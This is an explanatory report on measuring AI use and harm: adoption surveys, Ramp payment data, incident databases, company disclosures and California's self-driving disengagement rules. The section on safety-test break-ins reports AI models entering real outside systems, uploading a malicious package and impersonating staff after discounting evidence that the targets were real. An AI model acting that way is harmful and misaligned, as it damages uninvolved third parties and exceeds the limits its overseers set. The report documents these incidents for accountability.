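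| Allen, Census survey | Firms using AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 41% |
| Allen, worker survey | Workers using generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
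| Allen, executive survey | Labour force at firms that have adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Ramp | Ramp customers that paid for AI | December 2025 | 46.6% |
| The Brussels Times, Eurostat survey | EU firms with at least 10 employees using AI | 2025 | 20% |

Executives may know about tools that the person filling in the Census form has never heard of. They may also exaggerate. Allen suggests that senior leaders now face pressure to present AI as a way to become more efficient. Or they may be counting very light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

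Worker surveys don't always agree with one another either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab compared three and found that AI use at work was approaching 50% in two but had recently fallen in the third. Some surveys only appear to disagree because they use different denominators. One found that 33% of workers who use generative AI use it daily, while Bick and colleagues found that 12% of all workers do. Since 41% of workers use it, the first figure is equivalent to about 13% of all workers, so the two results nearly match.

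### Ramp's payment records

Ramp uses payment records to measure AI adoption without surveying firms. LPL's *AI Adoption Rates Will Likely Rise From Here* explains that Ramp looks for AI companies among the merchants its customers pay, and for AI products in the details of their receipts and bills. A payment is good evidence that a firm bought AI, and Ramp's index comes out every month. But Ramp publishes the index voluntarily, the data covers only its own customers, and outsiders can't reproduce the results without its records.

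The index's sample has also grown, from about 40,000 businesses when LPL described it to more than 70,000 in Ramp's summer 2026 report. If newer customers are more or less likely to buy AI than older ones, the average can change even when no business changes what it buys.

People tend to leave out these limits when they quote the index. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) describes the result as "over half of U.S. businesses". The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) likewise states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, although its data notes refer readers to details on how well the index reflects American business. The bank recently made the figures easier to find by adding 14 Ramp series to FRED, its public database, but they still come from Ramp's customers, who aren't typical of U.S. businesses.

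The Census figures suggest how untypical Ramp's customers are. Only 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in October 2026, so Ramp's figure would be too high even if all its customers were that large. Industry doesn't explain the gap either, because in November 2025 Ramp's figure was 45%, while fewer than 40% of firms in the information sector, which had the highest use, reported using AI. Ramp's customers must be more likely to use AI than other firms of their size and industry, unless many firms that pay for AI don't report it to the Census Bureau.

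When the index was flat in November 2025, Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* asked whether the bubble was popping. The next month the index rose by 1.6 points, its biggest rise since April. A single month of Ramp's data is therefore as weak a basis for predicting a slowdown as Apollo's chart was. Ramp still deserves credit for giving a flat month such an unflattering headline.

Anyone measuring AI use from payment records must also decide whether to count firms that have stopped paying. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* calls a firm an adopter if it has ever paid for AI, and a user if it pays in a given period. If 100 firms subscribe in January and 60 cancel in March, there are 100 adopters in April but 40 users. The number of adopters can never fall, whereas Ramp's monthly rate can.

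### What surveys and invoices miss

A firm may not recognise the AI it uses, particularly when it comes inside other software. For this reason, some of the businesses that the Census Bureau interviewed had initially said they did not use AI. Payment records miss the same use, because the invoice is for the other software. In December 2025 only 4.3% of Ramp's customers counted as paying Google for AI, and Ramp warned that it was probably missing many that used Gemini through their ordinary Google Workspace plans. Low figures for some kind of embedded AI in both a survey and a payment index are therefore weak evidence that few firms use it.

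Adoption rates also count light and heavy users alike. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In Ramp's data on its customers' spending, the median adopter spent $12 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1% spent $7,401, according to TechInformed.

Surveys are worst at measuring automated use of AI. If a firm's software sends a model 10,000 requests overnight, no worker has any use to report, and a survey of firms still counts the firm as one adopter. An invoice records the cost of those requests, but spending can fall when prices do, even if use is rising. Allen points out that a few activities, such as software engineering, might use enough tokens to justify much of the investment in AI, which an adoption rate couldn't show.

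Workers may also hide their AI use from employers. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the gap between surveys, because executives already report so much adoption. But the Census data suggest that firms miss a lot of it. Firms that reported AI use by their workers accounted for 41% of employment, and 41% of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their job. If both figures were right, nearly everyone at those firms would have to use AI, and nobody anywhere else. Even counting only the 35% of workers who had used it in the past week, six in seven workers at those firms would have to be users. The two surveys cover slightly different populations, since the Census one leaves out government, but the more likely explanation is that many firms don't know their workers use AI.

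### Where outside figures and company data agree

Surveys and company data disagree about how many Americans use AI. Microsoft estimated that 33.0% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used it in the second quarter of 2026, but in survey data that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks, 62% of respondents reported using generative AI in May. Nearly 90% of those users said they used it every week, so occasional use doesn't explain the gap. Microsoft's figure is probably too low, because it estimates phone use indirectly and tracks only certain services. Survey respondents may also count things that Microsoft doesn't, such as the AI summaries at the top of search results.

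The two sources agree much better about growth. Microsoft's American figure rose by about 17% from the second half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. The share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the past week rose by about 11%, from 35.2% in November to 39.2% in the second quarter. Although the periods differ in length, both increases work out to roughly 2% a month. The comparison is rough because Microsoft's figure includes personal use, but it suggests that either source can show the trend even if both have the level wrong.

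Surveys can also help explain why work made up a shrinking share of messages on personal ChatGPT accounts in OpenAI's logs. This was perhaps partly because workers had moved to company accounts, and surveys cover workers whichever account they use. In the year to November 2025, the share of workers using generative AI for their job rose by 31%, while the share of people using it outside work rose by 26%. The falling share in the logs therefore did not mean that people were giving up AI at work. There may still have been a real shift towards personal messages, because someone can start using AI at work and still send most of their messages from home.

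Ramp's index showed Anthropic's growth months before Anthropic published its accounts. In December 2025, 16.7% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 36.8% paid OpenAI. In its spring report, Ramp predicted that Anthropic could soon overtake OpenAI, and by October 2026 it had. Anthropic's stock-market filing that month showed that its revenue had more than doubled between the first and second quarters. Nobody could have predicted the size of that increase from the index, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a few very large customers and the index counts each as one business.

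The share of Ramp's customers that pay OpenAI levelled off after late 2025, while OpenAI's announced weekly users grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion. The two trends are compatible because most of those users are outside the United States or don't use ChatGPT through a business that pays for it. But OpenAI's announcements alone would not have shown that its growth had stalled among American businesses that use Ramp.

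## Incident databases and companies' own incident disclosures

Outsiders can measure AI use through surveys and payment records, without the companies' help, but these sources show little about harm. Outsiders rely mostly on incident databases for that, which volunteers, researchers and an intergovernmental body compile from news reports. AI companies have better records of what goes wrong with their products but publish only a small part of them.

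### From harm to database entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harm that will probably never reach an incident database. A lender in a country where few people speak English uses an AI credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes. For the harm to be recorded, an applicant would have to notice that something was wrong and connect it to the AI. Some record of the decision would have to survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database would then have to pick up the report, which would have to fit its definition of an incident. In the example, no applicant can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system. A shocking answer from an American chatbot, by contrast, can go viral and pass through all these stages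 within days.

The number of entries is roughly the product of four numbers:

entries = use × harm per use × chance of detection × chance of publication.

Detection means somebody notices the harm and blames the AI. Publication covers every later step, up to and including the editor's approval. The table shows an invented example.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
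| Harms per million uses | 10 | 6 |
| Total harms | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Chance of detection | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of publication | 20% | 20% |
| Database entries | 20 | 60 |

The number of entries triples from 20 to 60, even though each use has become 40% less likely to cause harm. Total harm rises by only half. The rest of the increase comes from people getting better at noticing harm, perhaps because they have read about earlier cases. A reader couldn't work out any of this from the two counts alone.

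Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to about 33%. Matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in one database and from 8 to 77 in another. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles from the second database's entries, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

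The estimated shares are probably much too high, because they rely on OpenAI's tests of how its models handle "challenging" conversations about suicide, and the models should handle ordinary ones better. The researchers also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. After allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, they found only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. Even this rough attempt is more informative than the number of entries.

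### Three collections built mainly on news

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that AI developers could learn from failures as airlines do. Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors group them into incidents. An incident can be an alleged harm or a near miss, so nobody has to prove that the AI was at fault. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, so a small group has a large influence on what it contains.

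The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. The OECD introduced this method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries to match, which should make them comparable with newer ones.

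The "hazard" category in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is very broad. In November 2026, it included Norway's limits on new data centres and a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. Hazards made up 37% of entries in spring 2026. Articles that appear more than four days after an event may also create a second entry for it, which inflates the total further.

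The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. It doesn't collect incidents itself, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Several language models matched or beat that score, but 0.31 is low, and a chart of "severe" incidents depends heavily on who or what rated them.

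| Collection | Where entries come from | Who decides | Size in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted reports, mostly news | Human editors | Incident numbers up to 1828 |
| OECD monitor | Automated news search | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | Language model | No incidents of its own |

The OECD's total is about ten times the AI Incident Database's, but the difference in coverage is smaller. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined both databases with a third, AIAAIC. Removing hazards and duplicates left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

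The number of entries is also a poor measure of harm. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database's front page showed one entry for a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people using voice-changing software, and one for a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan without injuring anyone. Splitting the scam into 20,000 entries would make the database useless for browsing, but a reader who wants to know how much harm AI does can't just add up the entries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could record a single scandal or a separate harm to each family, and it isn't clear when the harm began or ended.

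### What a rising count can show

The AI Incident Database added 108 incident numbers between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 between May and July. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) against treating such batches as a measure of how often harm occurred. He had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local news. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. This was useful because the foreign press had mostly ignored these cases, but the number of Kosovo entries reflects his research more than whether AI fakes are unusually common there.

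A low starting point can also exaggerate growth. TIME reported in January 2026 that AI incident reports in the database had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but cautioned that media attention explained part of the rise. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found that the database took in fewer reports in 2022 because of a limitation in data collection, so some of the later growth may be a recovery from that dip.

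The OECD team tries to correct for media attention by dividing incidents by all AI events in the news. In January 2026, OECD (2026) described this rate as stable although the number of incidents was rising, and by November the monitor's home page described it as falling. Neither finding means that AI has become safer per use, because the rate measures incidents against news coverage. If incidents double while a surge in investment stories triples the total number of AI events in the news, the rate falls by a third.

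In February, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. Because these are proportions, a theme can shrink when journalists lose interest in it or when something more dramatic happens elsewhere. The analysis is therefore a good guide to what the public hears about AI, but it is weak evidence of which harms are becoming more common.

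Harms that develop slowly barely appear in any of these counts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report. None of its incidents includes a child's own account, because all the reports came through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms.

Researchers can correct some of these problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing incident counts by estimated exposure, adjusting for reporting delays, and using Google search data to account for changes in public attention. But estimating exposure usually requires usage data from the companies. Without that data, the databases are most useful for showing that a kind of harm happens, which is often enough to justify further investigation.

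### How rarely developers respond

The AI Incident Database's editors hoped that companies would disclose what journalists couldn't find out. In 2023 they began tagging official responses, in which a developer or an organisation using its AI acknowledges an incident and ideally explains what went wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. Only 163 reports, concerning 48 incidents, had the tag, and 97% of those reports didn't meet the editors' definition. Most reported statements by parents, legislators or other people, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist.

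That left five official responses. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the maker of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to learn from their mistakes but didn't explain what they had learned. There may be more responses, since the database depends on someone submitting them, but a company that wanted its explanation on the record could easily have submitted it.

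Listed companies don't report many incidents to their investors either. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with the SEC filings that the companies involved made before and after each one. In half the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk in neither filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. Many incidents are too small to matter to shareholders, so this low rate doesn't mean that the companies broke the law. The study leaves out unlisted companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

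### The founder's diagnosis

McGregor had expected companies and governments to build their own databases and share their findings. After eight years, McGregor (2026) concludes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the field is probably "at an impasse". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that researchers can't analyse reports that developers keep to themselves.

McGregor blames liability for companies' reluctance to record AI failures. To sue over a defective product, a plaintiff has to show harm, and an honest internal account of what went wrong is ideal evidence, which courts can order a company to hand over. The companies that understand AI failures best therefore have the most reason not to write them down. Many do collect user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without calling anything a harm.

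He proposes that companies record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. For governments, he recommends collecting security incidents first, because officials have decades of practice with software vulnerabilities and because companies object less. Both ideas seem realistic, but the first might improve products without adding to the public record. The second would cover hacking by AI agents but not a chatbot's part in a suicide.

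Insurers may find it easier to get incident data, since a company has to report a loss to be compensated for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers build a shared incident database from public sources and policyholders' records. The lead author has a commercial interest in the subject, as an employee of a firm that underwrites AI risks. The database would serve the insurance industry, and the public might see only summaries. It would also miss uninsured harms.

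### Break-ins during safety tests

Companies sometimes volunteer serious incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt to conceal their actions. UK government testers reported a separate case that is not among these four.

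CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed its models also entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported the same of Google in September. The timing looks a little like the unravelling that economists predict, but three companies over one summer are weak evidence for it. Meta and Google may have confirmed the incidents simply because journalists knew what to ask.

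Outsiders could have discovered parts of these incidents. Anyone can inspect a package in a public repository, and a hacked company may find traces of the intruder in its logs. But outsiders would have had much more trouble establishing that the intruder was a particular AI model that had been told it was in a simulation. An AI company also has a reason to disclose an incident first if a victim might go public, but that reason is much weaker when nobody outside has noticed anything.

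We can't use these disclosures to rank AI developers. The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies, but to compare that with Anthropic's four cases, we would need to know how many tests each developer ran and how many of those tests had a route to the internet. A developer that tests its models' hacking abilities more often will have more such accidents, even if its models are no more likely to cause one in a given test.

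In another case, the target published the account. In late October, AI agents run by a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated staff. Epoch did not name the models or their developers in its report, which became incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database, because it had not verified which ones were involved. Even a victim with technical expertise may therefore be unable to identify whose AI was responsible.

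### Threat reports

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports on people who misuse their models. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) summarises Anthropic's report of September 2026, whose cases include a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards, electronic warfare software in China, and guidance software for weapons in Yemen. OpenAI's reports from 2024 and 2025 cover influence campaigns and hacking.

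Outsiders could rarely have found these cases on their own. A journalist might discover the surveillance system in Mali, but probably not that someone had used Claude in connection with it. Anthropic publishes the reports to help governments, security teams and other AI developers spot similar threats, and as part of its approach to accountability. The reports are also good publicity, because they show the company catching criminals and spies. A company acting on either motive would tend to choose cases it had stopped.

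A collection of cases can't show what share of users are malicious or how many the company missed, and it may mix blocked attempts with ones that did real damage. Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that AI companies should report on a regular schedule, using uniform methods and standard formats that allow comparison. Their recommendations come from Partnership on AI, which employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope's, but the point is sound. A threat report could, for example, give the number of accounts reviewed and the number banned for each kind of misuse.

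### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

The estimate appeared in an update on OpenAI's work to prevent suicide and self-harm. By then the press had covered several suicides of people who had confided in chatbots, and families had begun to sue. In the same update, OpenAI published test results in which its newest model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm much better than older ones, so the company had good news to publish with the bad. It gave some of these results only as charts or relative changes, which outsiders had to convert into percentages.

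No outsider could have produced the 0.15% figure, because it required classifying private conversations. Surveys can cover part of the subject, but they can't easily establish what the chatbot answered. In one from October 2025, 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week.

OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure. If its method wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.1%, two-thirds of the published figure. The estimate describes users' distress rather than harm done by ChatGPT. Some of these people would have been suicidal without it, and some may have got help from it. To judge ChatGPT's effect, we would need to know how similar people fare when they don't use a chatbot.

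The estimate seems to have been a one-off. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues had to apply the same 0.15% to every month of 2024 and 2025, so their estimate of growth in these conversations comes entirely from growth in users. The first Signals release, also in 2026, didn't update the 0.15% figure. We can tell from one estimate that the problem is large, but we would need repeated estimates to tell whether it is getting worse.

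### Does candour make a company look worse?

Publishing this estimate made OpenAI look worse in at least one count of AI harms. The AI Incident Database has an entry based on an OpenAI statement about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count the harms described in matching entries, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from that entry and one other, an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026, so the count could not include one.

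Threat reports can also make a company that detects more misuse look worse. Suppose one company has 1,000 malicious users and catches half of them, while another has 2,000 and catches 5%. If both publish everything they catch, the first reports 500 cases and the second 100. The first company appears to have five times as many malicious users as the second, although it has half as many, and it could lower its reported count by cutting its detection team.

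For incident databases as a whole, though, candour probably explains little of the difference in how many entries companies have. Most entries come from the news, and companies report very few incidents themselves. OpenAI would have many entries even if it never published anything, because more than a billion people use its products and journalists often write about them. The penalty for candour mostly affects the few figures that only a company can produce, which are the ones outsiders need most.

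Requiring every company to answer the same question would remove most of this penalty. Even without such a rule, McGregor thinks companies have a reason to publish, because he believes AI products are getting safer and incident reporting is the best way to prove it. That argument should appeal most to companies with falling rates of harm, so the first to publish would probably not be typical.

### What lawsuits bring out

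Lawsuits can put private conversations on the public record, because a family that finds a relative's copy of a chat can quote it in a complaint. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added entries on ChatGPT's alleged role in a mass shooting at Florida State University and on conversations that preceded the suicide of a Montreal web developer. Such entries need the word "allegedly" because a complaint gives one side's account and usually selects the most damaging passages.

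A trial can bring out more, because the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases waiting on the outcome. But many cases end before trial. In January, Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. Settlements usually leave the company's records private.

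The threat of litigation also affects what companies write down, as McGregor describes, and sometimes what they tell investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found seven incidents in which a company had disclosed the type of risk involved before the incident but left it out of its next filing. Four of these omissions followed a settled lawsuit. Those companies may have had good reason to consider the matter closed, but a settlement doesn't prevent the same kind of harm from happening again.

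Courts are least useful for harm spread thinly over many people. Someone whose relative died after months of conversations with a chatbot can sue, but hardly anyone can sue over AI making the news less reliable. In the filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of incidents that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

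## Disengagement reports from self-driving tests in California

Makers of self-driving cars have had less choice about reporting failures than most AI developers. Since 2014, California has required companies testing these cars on its public roads to report disengagements, which are switches from automated to human control. This is the longest-running requirement of its kind, so it provides the best evidence of what happens when a company must report its failures but decides which ones count.

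### What companies had to count

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit for self-driving vehicles. Its 2014 rules allowed testing with a driver in the car. In April 2018 it added permits for driverless testing and for deployment, which means operating outside a test programme, including as a commercial taxi service. Thirty-six companies now hold a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, according to the California State Assembly.

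Until April 2026, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted a switch out of autonomous mode only if the technology had failed or safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control". In a driverless car, the switch had to be necessary for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

Each annual report covered 1 December to 30 November. For every disengagement, the company gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. The company also reported how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

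A driver who took over to park at the end of a shift did not have to report it. A takeover near a wobbling cyclist was much harder to classify. Whether safety required it depended on what the car would have done next, which nobody could see once the driver had taken over.

Even the California DMV has described the rule inconsistently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes describes the old requirement as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the text of the rule was clearly narrower. If the regulator could read it that broadly, some companies probably did too, while others reported only what the text required.

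### How the reports became a ranking

Because the reports gave both disengagements and miles, anyone could calculate miles per disengagement. A company with 50 disengagements in 100,000 miles, for example, had driven 2,000 miles per disengagement. News stories regularly ranked companies by this figure, but the DMV discouraged the practice. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

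A company's instructions to its test drivers can greatly change its miles per disengagement. Suppose two companies with equally good cars each drive 100,000 miles. Each company's cars meet 200 awkward situations and would mishandle 10 of them. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they do so all 200 times. The second tells its drivers to take over only when the car is clearly making a mistake, and they do so 10 times. If both report every takeover, the first company has 500 miles per disengagement and the second has 10,000. The second company looks 20 times better, although its cars are no better and its testing is more dangerous because its drivers have less time to react.

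The first company could close the gap without changing anything on the road. It could replay the 200 situations in a simulator, conclude that the car would have handled 190 of them, and report only the other 10. That is a defensible reading of "required", but outsiders would have to trust the simulator.

Easy routes also improve the figure. If a car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles on city streets and every 20,000 miles on freeways, it will average about 1,900 miles per disengagement when its miles are split equally between the two, and about 6,900 when 90% of them are on freeways. Readers couldn't correct for this because companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven.

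Small test programmes are hard to rank. A company that drives 5,000 miles without a disengagement has no finite figure for miles per disengagement, and would come top of any ranking by that measure. But a car that needs a takeover every 1,700 miles on average would have about a 5% chance of driving 5,000 miles without one.

The reports also left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states, so the figures depended partly on where each company did its early testing. A company that found most of its software's faults in Arizona could report fewer disengagements in California than one that did all its early testing in San Francisco.

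### The most advanced service leaves the data

The largest gap was that companies didn't have to report disengagements for driving under a deployment permit. Once a company's cars were good enough to carry paying passengers, the reports no longer included their miles on that service.

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, 4.192 million of them driverless. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the State Assembly. If that period began in January 2023, Waymo averaged about 22 million miles a year, roughly two and a half times the whole industry's test miles in the year to November 2025.

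This comparison is rough because the periods differ and the Assembly doesn't split Waymo's miles by permit. Some of the 61.5 million were probably test miles too. But Waymo drove 32.3 million of them with passengers, and a company needs a deployment permit to charge for rides. Those miles alone average nearly 12 million a year, so most driverless driving in California was probably outside the disengagement reports.

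The exemption could also make the whole industry appear to get worse. Suppose the leading company drives a million test miles with 50 disengagements, and its rivals together drive a million with 1,000. The industry average is about 1,900 miles per disengagement. If the leader then moves all its driving to a deployment permit, the average falls to 1,000, even though no company's cars have changed. ChatGPT's consumer data has a similar problem when employees move their work to company accounts.

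### Why the state replaced the measure

The DMV's draft rules of April 2025 still included disengagement reports. The industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding them, according to the California DMV, and argued that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons that have little to do with safety. The department agreed and dropped the reports from the final rules, adopted on 28 April 2026. The companies' criticism was sound, as the example of the two test drivers shows. But they also had an interest in getting rid of a figure that embarrassed some of them, and they proposed one of its replacements, a count of system failures.

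The DMV had a separate reason to count stuck cars. According to the Assembly, they had become common, but the department knew of them only from social media and news reports. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority, relying partly on emergency calls, described cars that had blocked lanes for minutes to hours. It thought the reported cases were probably a fraction of the total, because most happened late at night and many witnesses wouldn't think to call 911.

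During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, with traffic signals out, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one of those calls was on hold for 53 minutes. The count of stops presumably came from Waymo's own records, since a collection of videos could not have produced such an exact figure.

The new measures come from California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for test permits and, for deployment, from the Assembly's summary.

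| Measure | What a company must report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably | Yes | No | Yes |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stopped in an active traffic lane, couldn't continue, and needed retrieval or a human to drive it, on the scene or remotely | No | Yes | Yes |
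| Hard braking | The car slowed by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total miles | Miles driven in autonomous mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared for half a second slows by 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph, just enough to count as a hard-braking event. That is firm braking, at about 60% of the acceleration due to gravity.

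Companies must now report on their testing every month instead of once a year, even when they have nothing to report. These duties began on 26 August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. The last disengagement reports cover testing through November 2025, so there is a gap of almost nine months and no overlap that researchers could use to connect the two series.

### What the new measures fix

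The biggest improvement is that deployed services must now report their miles and immobilisations, so a company no longer drops out of the data when it moves from testing to deployment. The mileage could also be used to calculate crash rates for California, which federal crash reports don't allow on their own because they lack total miles driven. Immobilisation reports should be more useful than videos of stuck cars because they include how long each car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck within 50 metres.

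Cautious test drivers should no longer make a company look worse. In the example above, neither company would have to report the 190 takeovers in which the car would have handled the situation itself. Companies must also report system failures, even if a simulation predicts that they wouldn't have led to a crash.

But companies still decide what counts as a failure. The definition covers a "malfunction" and includes cases in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". Suppose a sensor had stopped working in 2 of the 10 situations the car would have mishandled, and in the other 8 the software ran normally but misjudged another road user. A company that counts all 10 would have one failure every 10,000 miles, while one that counts only the broken sensors would have one every 50,000.

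Companies also have to judge what counts as an immobilisation. Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips after the power cut, so many of the 1,593 stops might not have met the new definition. A car that waits 15 minutes for advice from a remote assistant, who can guide it but doesn't drive it, blocks the lane as much as one that waits for a tow truck, but only the car waiting for a tow clearly meets the definition. Yet the reporting form lists a remote assistant's command as one way a car may have been moved, so companies could reasonably disagree about whether to count stops that ended this way.

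Hard braking is more objective, since the car's instruments record it and the thresholds are numerical. But the measure doesn't apply to deployed services, which drive most of the miles. Hard braking matters for those services because a car that brakes without warning may be hit from behind. A study cited by the Assembly found that 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The measure also leaves out most streets in San Francisco, where speed limits are usually below 35 mph.

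The DMV chose the faster roads because unexpected braking is more dangerous there, and it worried that reports of harmless braking would mislead the public. That is reasonable, but companies report total miles without separating them by speed limit. A company that drives mainly on slow streets will therefore have few reported hard-braking events per mile, no matter how its cars brake. Easy routes still distort the other measures too, because companies must give the coordinates of each failure but not the types of road that make up their total miles.

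The reports also still exclude simulation and most testing in other states. Makers of heavy trucks are a partial exception, because they can count some out-of-state miles towards the distance they must drive before getting a permit if they give California the same data about those miles.

Companies now have more to lose by reporting a high number. A second order, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment permits, requires applicants to report their failures or immobilisations and hard-braking events from the previous 12 months. Too many could presumably delay a commercial launch. It also lets the department suspend a permit over misleading data, which should discourage false reports but will do less to stop companies from reading "malfunction" narrowly.

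The public may see less than the DMV does. Companies must supply a redacted version of the data they submit and justify each claim of confidential business information. Anyone may then be able to obtain the redacted version under public-records law.

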